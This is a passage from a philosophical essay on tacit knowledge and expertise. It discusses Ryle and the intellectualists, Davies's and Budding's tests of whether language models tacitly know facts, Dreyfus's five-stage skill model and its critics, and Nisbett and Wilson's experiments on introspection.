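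Evidence from brain injury seems to favour Ryle's side. After surgery for epilepsy, a patient known as HM could not form new memories of facts or events, but over ten trials he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror. Critics of intellectualism conclude that his improvement was not a gain in propositional knowledge, since he retained no new facts. Stanley, Pavese and others reply that HM could not do the task intentionally until somebody reminded him at each trial what it was, so his performance depended partly on facts. This does not explain why he improved, since he needed the same reminder on the first day and the last. Some intellectualists accept this and treat motor control either as a precondition of know-how or as a further, non-conceptual kind of practical representation.

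The argument from grammar is harder to make for Russian than for English. English uses the same verb in "knows how" and "knows where", but Russian has a separate verb for knowing how to do something, and that verb never takes a clause stating a fact. Intellectualists answer that if a Russian sentence and its English translation are true in the same circumstances, an analysis of one applies to the other. But they are assuming that the English analysis is correct.

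None of these objections is decisive. The beginner's case shows that intellectualists need something like a practical mode. The more ability they include in it, the less their disagreement with Ryle affects what anyone should expect from a skilled person.

### Facts that their holder cannot state

A common objection to intellectualism is that people can state what they know propositionally, so a skill that its holder cannot explain must be something else. Intellectualists reject the premise that people can always state such knowledge. Stanley imagines a punch-drunk boxer who cannot describe how he fights left-handed opponents but can act it out and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." He expresses a truth, although the sentence means little to anyone who does not see the movement. Similarly, nobody doubts that a person who says "That is going to be trouble" may know it, though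 the sentence also depends on its context. Other intellectualists add that the concepts that guide a person's movements may differ from those she uses in speech, so she could know a proposition without having the words for it.

Experts can also be wrong about their own skill. When players catch a ball, their eyes repeatedly jump ahead of it, but the players believe they are watching it the whole time. This looks like know-how without the matching belief. Intellectualists can reply with Robert Stalnaker's account of belief, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A player who regularly catches balls by letting her eyes jump ahead therefore believes, in this sense, that this is a way to catch them, even while she sincerely denies it.

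An expert's skill can therefore be propositional even if she cannot say what it is, so intellectualism does not help anyone who hopes to audit her by asking for her reasons. The reply also sets a low bar for belief. If a disposition to act is enough, a system's statements about itself no longer matter, and one might start attributing knowledge to machines based on their behaviour alone. Martin Davies proposed a stricter test, in which the causes of the behaviour also matter.

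### Davies's three conditions

Davies's 1990 article *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* looks for a kind of rule knowledge between that of a program that retrieves a written rule when needed and that of a system that merely behaves in accordance with the rule. Behaviour alone doesn't settle which rule a system knows, because different rules can fit the same behaviour. Budding gives the example of a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit both the rule that cats have pointy ears and dogs have floppy ones and a rule about the shape of their pupils. W.V. Quine had made the same complaint about tacit knowledge of grammar. Many sets of rules fit what a speaker says, so he asked what could make one of them the set that guides her.

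Davies's answer is that a system tacitly knows a rule if its internal causes are organised in the way the rule describes. Budding illustrates this with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin". It always gets them right, whether the sentence is "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" or "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". To have tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it must meet three conditions:

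- **Semantic description.** Its inputs and outputs must stand for something. These do, because they are words.
- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs that share a meaning must produce their outputs through a shared internal cause. One mechanism must lie behind all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, and another behind all the answers about the Brandenburg Gate.
- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs that share a meaning must also share some physical property that sends them to that mechanism. For example, one unit or pattern of activity might switch on for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Davies's "syntax" has nothing to do with grammar here.

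A second network might instead have memorised each sentence separately with its answer. The two networks would give the same answers to the training sentences, but an experimenter could tell them apart by altering their internal mechanisms. Changing the shared mechanism in the first network changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, whereas changing the mechanism behind one sentence in the second changes only the answer to that sentence. Quine's question therefore has an experimental answer, at least for systems whose internals researchers can alter.

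Davies thought neural networks of the usual kind would fail the third condition. They represent a word as a pattern spread over many units, and the pattern varies with context, so the pattern for "coffee" differs somewhat between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the coffee patterns have no single property in common, nothing guarantees that they engage the same mechanism, and the networks fail the second condition too. Paul Smolensky, a theorist of such networks, reached a similar conclusion. As *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes his view, a theory of the rules can describe an idealised part of what a network does, but tacit knowledge of those rules does not explain why the network does it.

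The strict test puts a network with overlapping patterns in the same class as a table of memorised answers, because neither has an exactly shared cause. This is odd because the network, unlike the table, can often answer new questions.

### Budding's case for language models

Budding relaxes the third condition. Inputs with similar meanings need not share an identical property, as long as the network represents them by similar patterns, so that they set off the same processing. She argues that transformers do this through their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Words with similar meanings get similar lists.

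This revision seems fair, because Davies wanted the shared property only to ensure that the right inputs reach the right mechanism. Similarly, keys that differ slightly can open a lock by the same mechanism.

However, Budding overstates the role of the embedding layer. In a standard transformer, that layer gives a token the same list of numbers whatever surrounds it, so "coffee" enters the network identically in both of Davies's phrases and at that point meets even his strict condition. Difficulties arise later, when attention mixes in the context, and with descriptions that share no words. "The Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower built for the 1889 World's Fair" can end up close together only if several layers of processing bring them there, and whether this happens is an empirical question.

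Her evidence comes from early experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues, published in 2022 as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first tried to find where a language model stores a fact. They gave it a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and corrupted its internal activity until it no longer answered "Paris". Then they restored the original activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. Layers near the middle of the network mattered most, especially their multilayer perceptrons, the part of each transformer block that comes after attention.

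Meng and colleagues then treated such a layer as a memory. A pattern standing for the subject arrives as a key, k, and a matrix of weights, W, turns it into a value, v = Wk, which carries properties of the subject such as its location. To change the fact, they replaced W with a slightly different matrix. In simplified form:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ, with uᵀk\* = 1

Here k\* is the key for the Eiffel Tower, v\* is a value that makes the model name a different city, and u is a list of numbers that controls which keys the change affects. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output shifts by (v\* − Wk\*) times uᵀk. The output therefore shifts by nearly the full amount for a paraphrase whose key is very close to k\*, and hardly at all for a sentence about the Brandenburg Gate if uᵀk is close to zero for its key.

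The edits mostly had the effect Davies's test requires. Changing the answer to one sentence usually changed the answers to its paraphrases and usually left unrelated facts unchanged. In Budding's example, after an edit moves the tower to Berlin, the model describes passing the Brandenburg Gate on the walk there. A model that had memorised each sentence separately would not do this. Budding concludes that there is compelling but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge.

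The editing results support her weakened condition well, because the edit could not have changed the answers to paraphrases unless they reached the edited layer as similar patterns. The results are weaker evidence that the model's original answer, "Paris", came from a shared cause in that layer, since the formula installs a new association whatever the layer was doing before. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits at other places in the network worked about as well, including places that the restoring method had not picked out. Budding takes this objection seriously and suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers. A shared cause could also be spread over several layers, but the experiments have not yet isolated it.

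Her conceptual argument succeeds, but her empirical one is incomplete. Later researchers have looked for shared causes more directly by studying the internals of newer models.

Even a complete success would establish less than the phrase "tacit knowledge" suggests. In this example, the model knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which is a proposition it will state when asked. This knowledge is tacit only because the network contains no sentence that states it. The retina network would be a better test of unexplained skill. If one internal cause responded to branching across all the photographs, and altering that cause changed the answers accordingly, the network would tacitly know, in Davies's sense, that men's retinal vessels branch more than women's.

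Budding deliberately leaves open whether to call such a state knowledge. Gareth Evans argued that people can put a belief to many uses, but use tacit knowledge of grammar only for a narrow range of tasks, such as forming sentences. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed can take another road, warn a friend or win a bet. By this standard, the stored fact about the tower is more like a belief than a rule of grammar is, because it affects answers about both cities and walking routes.

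### Why opacity is not tacit knowledge

Being hard to interpret does not show that a network has tacit knowledge, since a network with random weights is as hard to interpret as a trained one and knows nothing. *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?* (Thalmann, 2026) rightly rejects the common inference that networks have tacit knowledge because they have skills nobody can explain, just as experts have skills they cannot explain themselves.

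Thalmann's positive case starts from Polanyi's example of recognising a face. The features a person relies on work as clues because together they mean something to her. A network that labels a picture "cat" also combines many small details. But Thalmann argues that the result means nothing to the network beyond its role in an optimisation problem, and that it counts as an answer about cats only because people treat it as one. The network is like a hammer, which has a purpose only in a carpenter's hands. The network also has no body with which to act and fail, and its contact with the world comes through texts and labels that record what people have already found worth noticing.

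Thalmann also draws on the philosophers Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton, who separate codifying a skill from articulating it. A violin teacher may be unable to write down general instructions for the right bow pressure, but she can demonstrate it, listen to a pupil and say "less, like that". On their account, tacit knowledge resists codification but can still be articulated. If so, the fact that nobody can turn a network into a rulebook shows only that its skill is uncodified, not that the network has a practical grasp it could convey in some other way.

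The last part of the case concerns membership in a practice. Harry Collins holds that the tacit knowledge specialists share as a community stays current only through continued social life. Developers could keep retraining a model on new text, but Thalmann answers that the model would still learn from traces of the practice without taking part in it. Mizrahi's point about accountability also applies, since colleagues can correct or exclude a doctor, but a network does not answer to them for its mistakes.

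These are good reasons to deny that a network is a knower in Polanyi's sense, but they do not count against its having skill-based expertise. Thalmann grants that a trained network plausibly has a thin know-how, which consists in performing well within its field. The argument about meaning is also less secure than the point about opacity. An external standard of success does not show that a result means nothing to the system, since children learn to spell by standards that other people set. Thalmann also needs the premise that meaning requires a subject with a lived relation to the world. Davies's test does not require such a subject, so a network could pass it and still lack tacit knowledge as Thalmann understands it.

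*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) argues that deep networks do produce know-how. It relies on Ryle's remark about a boy who has learned chess so well that he may have forgotten how to recite the rules: "we do not care if he cannot also formulate them." One finds out whether someone can play by challenging her to a game.

Most philosophers on both sides of the know-how debate would say that know-how requires more than success. In an example by Katherine Hawley, Susie smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he hates the way she unconsciously taps the cigarette packet. Susie annoys him every time she tries, but she does not know how to annoy him, because she does not do it intentionally by any means she has grasped. If know-how requires the ability to do something intentionally, attributing it to the retina network requires treating its outputs as intentional actions, and a run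 of correct answers does not justify this. People also say that ants know how to carry food home. John McDowell replies that behaviour can be goal-directed like ours without being open to rational revision like ours, and this reply applies to networks too.

*Deep Learning and Knowledge* distinguishes know-how from what it calls knowledge with a rationale, which a theory explains and supports. In an example taken from Leibniz, every people known to the ancients saw day and night alternate within twenty-four hours, but no number of such observations would have revealed that the pattern fails near the poles. Astronomy explains both the pattern and the exception. The article argues that because networks are opaque, they generally do not produce knowledge with a rationale, though it allows for special cases.

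But a result can be transparent even when the system that found it is opaque. In July 2026 mathematicians learned of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when equations built from polynomials can be reversed. An AI model had helped find it, and *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* notes that a brief calculation verifies it. The retina network's answer about a single photograph comes with no such calculation.

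## Dreyfus's description of skilled know-how

Ryle and the intellectualists argued about what know-how is. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, started instead from what skilled action is like for the person doing it. He and his brother Stuart, a professor of operations research there, concluded that experts normally don't follow rules, even unconsciously. They used this to explain why rule-based programs fell short of human experts, and later to predict what neural networks could achieve.

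### Describing skill from the inside

Dreyfus uses phenomenology, a method that describes experience as a person has it before theorising about its causes. In one example, which he takes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, a carpenter may notice that a hammer is too heavy for the job. But when the work is going well, Dreyfus (2007) says, the carpenter does not apply concepts such as weight to the hammer.

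Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, show how Dreyfus used the method against his Berkeley colleague John Searle. Searle held that people who act intentionally experience themselves as causing their movements, and know what they are doing without observing it. Dreyfus responded that in ordinary activities such as playing tennis, driving to the office and gesturing in conversation, people act purposefully but without a constant sense of causing each movement. He liked to quote the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he often passed the ball and realised it only a moment later.

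If Searle's claim is about what acting is always like, one good counterexample refutes it. But Dreyfus also claimed that skilled people respond to their surroundings without any mental representation of them. Bird's remark does not show this, because his brain could have represented his teammate's position without him being aware of it. Gehrman and Schwenkler suggest that Dreyfus mainly wanted to offer a description at least as plausible as the standard one. That is a reasonable aim for phenomenology, though the Dreyfus brothers often claimed more.

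### Five stages, from rules to cases

The brothers' best-known description is of how adults learn a skill from instruction. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, divide the process into five stages and illustrate each with driving and chess:

1. A novice applies rules to features that anyone can recognise without experience. The learner driver shifts into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. The chess beginner learns a fixed value for each piece and exchanges pieces whenever she would capture more than she loses.
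2. An advanced beginner also uses things she has learned to recognise from examples. The driver shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing. The chess player attacks a weakened king's side, though nobody can give her an exact definition of one.
3. A competent performer now notices more than she can handle, so she chooses a plan that determines what matters. A driver leaving the freeway considers her speed and the road surface, decides that she is going too fast, and then decides whether to brake. A chess player who has decided to attack the king ignores the weaknesses this creates in her own position.
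4. A proficient performer sees what matters without choosing a plan, but still has to work out what to do. The driver feels that she is going too fast on a wet curve and then decides how to slow down. The chess master sees at once that she should attack and then calculates how.
5. An expert also sees what to do. The driver's foot comes off the accelerator without any decision. The grandmaster sees the best move and can play well at five to ten seconds a move.

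The brothers say that by the last stage the expert no longer uses rules. Good and bad results have strengthened some responses and weakened others, until the expert can tell apart a huge number of types of situation and has a response to each. They cite an estimate that a chess master can recognize 50,000 types of position. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, a 2021 restatement by the philosopher B. Scot Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus, adds a stage of mastery for experts who experiment to go beyond what normally works.

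Stuart Dreyfus also ran an experiment in which the international master Julio Kaplan added numbers read aloud to him at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games. This is good evidence that a strong player can find good moves with little conscious analysis. But the experiment tested only one player, and the brothers do not compare his moves with those he made at the same speed without the adding, or with hours to think. The experiment also could not rule out that Kaplan was following rules unconsciously, since the adding occupied only his conscious attention.

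Other theories of learning describe a similar change. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) groups the Dreyfus model with the psychologist Paul Fitts's three phases of motor learning and John Anderson's three stages of cognitive skill. All three models begin with slow, deliberate use of instructions and end with fast, largely automatic performance. The Dreyfus model is distinctive in claiming that experts stop using the rules. However, an expert who had practised a rule until it ran without attention would not notice herself following it either.

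### Euthyphro and the forgotten rules

The brothers trace the belief in hidden rules back to Plato. In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets a prophet who claims to know which acts are pious, and asks him for a standard by which to judge any act. Euthyphro gives examples of gods and men doing things that everyone considers pious, but he cannot state the rule that makes them pious. Craftsmen, poets and statesmen could not state their rules either, and Socrates concluded that none of them knew anything. Plato, as the brothers read him, defended some of these experts by supposing that they had learned the principles in an earlier life and forgotten them.

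They find the same idea in the work of Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who built expert systems. Feigenbaum said that people think hard about the steps when learning to tie their shoes, but that after years of practice the knowledge is "compiled" and needs no attention. He tried to recover specialists' compiled rules by interviewing them. When he suggested a rule, they would agree with it and then add that anyone who had seen enough patients or rocks would know it wasn't true. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge was in danger of becoming "ten thousand special cases".

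The brothers think that is what expert knowledge is. When an interviewer insists on rules, the expert remembers the ones she learned at school and no longer uses, and a program built from them is at best competent. In *The socratic and platonic basis of cognitivism* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus says that Socrates was wrong to assume people get their rules by abstracting from cases, because learners move from abstract rules to particular cases.

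The *Euthyphro* is weak evidence for this. Euthyphro goes on to offer general definitions, such as that the pious is what the gods love, and Socrates finds fault with them. The dialogue also gives no reason to think that Euthyphro judges piety well. He is prosecuting his father for murder, which his family considers impious. Like the cook in the *Gorgias*, he may have no good account to give because he lacks the skill. Feigenbaum's specialists are a better example, since they presumably were good at their work. But their answer could mean either that they were using no rule or that they were using a more complicated one than Feigenbaum had suggested.

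If the brothers are right, demanding reasons from experts can make their testimony worse. They imagine a ballistics expert who has examined thousands of bullets and is certain which gun fired this one. A jury would dismiss him if he said only that, so he persuades them by describing individual marks and the principles connecting them, although that is not how he reached his conclusion. However, his certainty is not evidence of skill, because on the brothers' own model people become experts by experiencing the results of their judgements, and an examiner may seldom find out whether he identified the right gun.

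### What the brothers said about neural networks

In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) welcomed neural networks because the networks seemed to fit their model of skill. A programmer who writes rules needs a theory of the domain, which specifies the features that matter and how they combine. The designer of a network still chooses how to represent the inputs and outputs, which examples to use and how the weights will change, but does not need a theory of how to get from the inputs to the outputs.

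The article then asks how an experienced surgeon, teacher or manager handles a case that is similar to earlier ones but not identical. The brothers consider four answers:

- She unconsciously reasons from a theory of her field. They find this implausible because experts are so fast, because rule-based programs do worse than experts, and because networks can behave intelligently without applying a theory. They admit that it is "not provably mistaken".
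- Trial and error has shaped her brain, and nothing more general can be said about the result. They object that two networks can agree on every training case and still disagree on new ones, whereas human experts with different histories mostly agree.
- She remembers tens of thousands of cases and consults the most similar ones, as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon proposed. They object that nobody knows how she would measure similarity or choose between conflicting cases, and that networks do not store their examples separately.
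- Lessons in theory gave her and her fellow students similar connections in the brain, which experience then modified. This is the answer they accept.

On their account, becoming an expert is a gradual change in the brain that is "undescribable at any higher level of abstraction", in principle and not only for now. The early lessons influence this change, but nobody could recognise them in the expert's brain, even in principle.

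The brothers reach this conclusion by eliminating the alternatives, but they leave some out. One is a simple rule that a person follows without knowing it, like the gaze rule that Gigerenzer's outfielders use. The gaze rule is neither a theory of how balls fly nor a memory of earlier catches, and researchers can state it without mentioning neurons.

Their chess example also supports less than they claim. They suggest that when a player judges a position to be weak on the king's side, her brain activity resembles the pattern common to all the earlier examples she has seen. This pattern, they say, may have no more abstract description. But "weakness on the king's side" already describes what the pattern stands for in words that other chess players understand, even if the concept may lack an exact definition.

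Dreyfus and Dreyfus had made a more careful argument in 1988, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, about a small network that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. A few of its units roughly corresponded to features that people use, such as generation or nationality, but most did not. The brothers grant that one could always invent a name for whatever set of inputs switches a unit on, but they argue that these invented features would not capture the structure of the domain, because teaching the network one more fact could change what some of the units respond to.

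This is a good reason not to treat the invented features as a theory of families, but they may still have accurately described the network before the extra lesson. Only examining trained networks can settle whether they have useful descriptions.

### The tank story and the problem of generalising

Although networks fitted their model, the brothers doubted that networks would generalise as people do. They illustrated the problem with a story they called a legend. The army trained an early network to recognise tanks hidden among trees, using photographs of a wood with and without tanks. The network also did well on photographs that the researchers had held back from both sets, but it failed completely on new ones taken later. Somebody eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

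The photographs could be sorted by tanks or by shadows, since any set of examples fits more than one rule. People usually agree on which rule is sensible because they share a sense of what matters. The brothers concluded that a network would need the human brain's size, architecture, initial connections and "socialization" to share this sense. In the 1988 essay they had suggested that it might also need human needs and emotions, and a humanlike body that could be injured. They therefore thought that networks might become experts in isolated domains such as chess, but were pessimistic about general intelligence.

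### What later systems have borne out and overturned

Later networks have confirmed that a system can acquire skill without anyone supplying a theory of the domain. The retina network did so at a task for which specialists had no theory. The brothers were also right that nothing in principle prevented networks from mastering chess. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs, but it also searched through possible moves. In 2024, another DeepMind team trained a network on a conventional program's evaluations of positions, and it played online speed chess at grandmaster level without such a search. It resembles the expert the brothers describe, who chooses a move without working through continuations.

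The problem in the tank story is real, even if the story is a legend. Researchers documented the same kind of mistake in a network that recognised horses by a watermark.

Several other claims have proved wrong. The brothers thought that a network, like a human student, would have to begin with concepts and rules before learning from cases. AlphaZero began with random weights, and nobody taught it maxims about weak kings. *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, which was written in about 1997, judging by its text, also says that programs that follow rules had still not reached master-level performance. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using hand-built evaluation rules and an enormous amount of search. Its win shows that following rules can produce better play than that of human masters, though not that human masters play this way.

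Language models have overturned the broadest prediction. They have neither a brain's architecture nor a body, but they give sensible answers to new questions on a huge range of subjects. Rousse and Scapini (2026) defend the Dreyfus model in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, but accept that novices can now use AI to produce expert-level work. A defender could reply that learning from human writing is itself a kind of socialization. This may partly explain why the models so often share people's sense of what matters, but a defender who says this gives up the claim that a network needs a humanlike brain and body.

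Rousse and Scapini think expertise is shifting towards directing and checking AI's work, and that this takes human judgement no algorithm can automate. Their main example is Maya, an accountant who used ChatGPT to build a revenue-reporting system in software she had never used. She caught errors by comparing the results with her spreadsheets and the company's accounting system. For example, she noticed figures for a whole fiscal year when she had asked for particular days. But a program could make many of these comparisons. Maya's responsibility for the result is a better reason to keep her involved than the claim that her checks depend on intuition.

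### McDowell on concepts in action

John McDowell agrees with Dreyfus that people can act well without consulting rules, and he thinks that no set of principles captures what a kind person sees. But he holds that all human perception and action involve concepts, by which he means that people can always think about what they experience and use it as a reason. For example, someone who sees a shade of colour she has no name for can remember it and make judgements about it.

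In *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007), Dreyfus argued that when a person is fully absorbed in using a skill, its content is "non-conceptual, non-propositional, non-rational and non-linguistic". On his view, people who monitor what they are doing perform competently at best. His example was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who developed trouble throwing to first base, which Dreyfus blamed on thinking about the throw. McDowell replied that on his good days Knoblauch still understood that he was throwing to put a runner out at first base, though he may have paid no attention to what he was doing.

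A review of *Mind, Reason, and Being in the World*, a collection of essays on the dispute, finds this reply insufficient. Knoblauch's reason explains why he threw the ball, but not why he released it at that moment and at that angle. If Dreyfus is right, a more detailed explanation after the game would be a reconstruction rather than a report of what guided his arm.

This objection limits what an expert's reasons can reveal, but it does not make them worthless. Knoblauch's statement of his goal could be faithful even if he had no idea how he controlled the throw. A coach could ask him to find out whether he had chosen the right base, but would do better to film his throws to find out why they were going wrong.

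### Montero on thinking during performance

The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former ballet dancer, rejects Dreyfus's description of the experience. She reports deliberating during performances about how to respond to the music. Dancers may whisper instructions to themselves, such as "stretch-lift-whoosh", to stay focused. In her experience, performances danced on autopilot lack spark. She also points out that Knoblauch never said that thinking had caused his trouble. The same review adds evidence that highly experienced pilots do more analysis of situations than less experienced ones, and that this helps them respond quickly to problems.

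Rousse and Dreyfus reply that Montero and other critics have attacked a caricature. The Dreyfus brothers wrote that "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions; they do what normally works", but they were describing only times when things are proceeding normally. In an unfamiliar situation, an expert may have no intuition to follow and may go back to rules. An expert who does have an intuition may also question it, which Rousse and Dreyfus call perspectival deliberation.

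Rousse and Dreyfus illustrate this with the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in Montana. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, was leading his crew uphill through tall grass, away from a fast-moving fire, when he lit the grass ahead of them and told the men to lie down in the burned patch. They thought he had gone mad and ran on, and 13 of them died. Dodge survived in the ashes. Rousse and Dreyfus propose that he had vaguely sensed that the grass might matter, and that concentrating on it let him see the situation in a new way. But they are reconstructing his experience from accounts of the disaster, and the events are also consistent with Dodge having reasoned that fire cannot burn the same grass twice.

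The condition about normal circumstances makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. Montero's dancers think while performing works they have rehearsed many times, which seem like normal circumstances. A defender could say that at those moments the dancers are falling back to competence or working towards mastery, and so are not performing as experts. But if thinking is enough to place an expert in another stage, no evidence could count against the theory. Stichter made a similar complaint about a definition of skill that excludes anyone who cannot explain their skill. To avoid this problem, defenders need a way to identify normal circumstances that does not depend on whether the expert is thinking.

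Rousse and Scapini also try to accommodate the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson's view that elite skill comes from effortful practice on particular weaknesses. They say that experts who want to keep learning deliberately return to this kind of practice. This fits awkwardly with the Dreyfus brothers' earlier account of a competent driver who has nearly caused a crash. The brothers said she was more likely to become an expert if she felt the fright deeply but did not analyse what had gone wrong.

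### Gobet on chunks and search

The psychologist Fernand Gobet agrees with the Dreyfus brothers that intuition is central to expertise, but thinks that psychologists can describe how it works. In *Three Views on Expertise*, Gobet (2017) sets out a theory in which chess players learn chunks, groups of pieces that they recognise as a unit. Some chunks grow into templates, which have slots for details that vary. Practice then links patterns to actions, so that seeing an open line, for example, may prompt a player to put a rook on it. Gobet and his colleagues have turned the theory into computer programs that simulate human performance. The theory includes estimates such as eight seconds to learn a new chunk and a visual short-term memory of about four items.

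On this theory, experts can see good moves at once but be unable to say why, because they may not be aware of the patterns that prompted them. Some links between patterns and actions were never conscious, so the expert has not forgotten a rule she once knew. Gobet can therefore explain the experience the brothers describe without concluding that expertise is indescribable. A program that fits the data offers a detailed description above the level of neurons, which the brothers' claim rules out, although it does not prove that the brain works in the same way.

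Gobet also objected in 2018 that the brothers denied that experts search, or work through possible moves and replies, and that they ignored evidence from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. De Groot had asked strong players to think aloud, and all the published records from his standard experiment contained search.

In *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, Stuart Dreyfus and Rousse called this a straw man. *Mind over Machine*, the Dreyfus brothers' 1986 book, describes masters who examine sequences of moves and then judge the resulting positions intuitively. Stuart Dreyfus had also discussed De Groot in a 1982 paper, where he argued that looking ahead works in chess because an imagined position is as meaningful to a player as a real one, which may not be true in other fields. He added that strong masters still play at expert level with only ten seconds a move,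 so calculation cannot be crucial.

Gobet (2018) responded in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)* by quoting the book. The book also says that experts do not need "calculative problem solving" when they deliberate. Two of De Groot's three positions were arguably unusual, but the third was normal. Several players compared it to positions or openings they knew, but they still searched.

Stuart Dreyfus and Rousse are right that the brothers never completely denied that experts search. But the evidence favors Gobet, because De Groot's players searched in a position where we would not expect them to if the brothers were right. The brothers could respond with their claim that the quality of a move "depends surprisingly little on anything beyond pure intuitive response". Fast chess does not establish this, since a grandmaster with ten seconds a move can beat most people and still play worse than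 she would with two hours. To test the claim, we would need to compare the same player's moves with and without time to search.

### What experience can show about mechanisms

Descriptions of experience can refute theories about experience. If a grandmaster playing at five seconds a move is not aware of comparing alternatives, her skill does not consist in consciously comparing them. Psychologists can also use such descriptions to identify what a theory has to explain, such as why a good move seems to come from nowhere. In *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, Gobet argues that first-person reports and experiments on chess lead to similar conclusions.

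But even careful observers such as Montero and Dreyfus give very different descriptions of what skilled action is like. The phenomenologist Dan Zahavi argues in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first person authority* that Dreyfus's "mindless" coping differs from what earlier phenomenologists described. He points out that Heidegger and Jean-Paul Sartre thought unreflective experience still includes an implicit awareness of oneself.

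People can also be sincerely wrong about what they are doing. In an experiment that Gobet describes, chess players found a familiar solution to a position and then said they were looking for a better one. Eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered to the familiar solution.

The larger difficulty is that, according to *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023), Dreyfus moves from claims about experience to claims about the brain without defending the step. He denies that people find their way around a city with an internal map, and says that what they have learned is "sedimented" in how the city looks to them. That describes their experience, and he writes as if it also described their brains. But a familiar street could look obviously right to someone because her brain has used something like a map.

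An expert who notices no rules might be using a practised rule, a learned link between a pattern and an action, or a process that has no general description. Her experience could be the same in all three cases, but her mistakes might differ. For example, chess beginners learn to exchange pieces whenever they would come out ahead, and opponents exploit this by sacrificing a valuable piece. If hurried experts fell for such sacrifices more often than for other traps of equal difficulty, that would suggest they still use the rule.

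The brothers also likened experts, who report no rules, to networks, which nobody has programmed with rules. But an expert or a network may still follow a rule. The outfielders did, and so did the network that relied on a watermark.

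## Experiments on how well human experts explain themselves

Experiments can sometimes show whether an expert follows a rule, even if her own experience does not. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) compared the reasons people gave with what had actually influenced them. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models.

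### Reasons that were not the causes

Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". The researchers expected this pair to make the students more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such questions, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained answers such as "Tide" by saying that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

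Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he wandered around the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some of them a useless cue, a weight twirling on a cord. They all said this cue had helped them and denied that the moving cord had.

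If people do not observe the causes of their judgements, their explanations must come from somewhere else. Nisbett and Bellows investigated this by asking women to read a file about an applicant for a counselling job. They varied whether the file said she was attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee at her interview, or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each of these five factors had influenced each rating. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such factors would influence such ratings. The table shows how closely the readers' reports correlated with the actual effects and with the outsiders' guesses, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

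| Quality rated | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on common beliefs about what affects such ratings. Those beliefs happen to be right about intelligence, so the readers' reports were accurate there, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate. Accuracy alone therefore does not show that someone has observed her own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This standard is useful for experts too, since a doctor can take a correct explanation from a textbook.

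These studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson admit. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The correlations in the table compare averages across only five facts, so they cannot show whether a particular reader knew what had influenced her. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their own results do not hold up given what the experimental situation encouraged people to say.

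More importantly for expertise, the participants were mostly students and shoppers with no special skill at the task. Stichter cites similar evidence about experts. When programmers build systems that follow the methods experts describe, the systems often behave quite differently from the experts. But he warns against concluding that experts can never explain their reasons accurately.

### Thinking aloud

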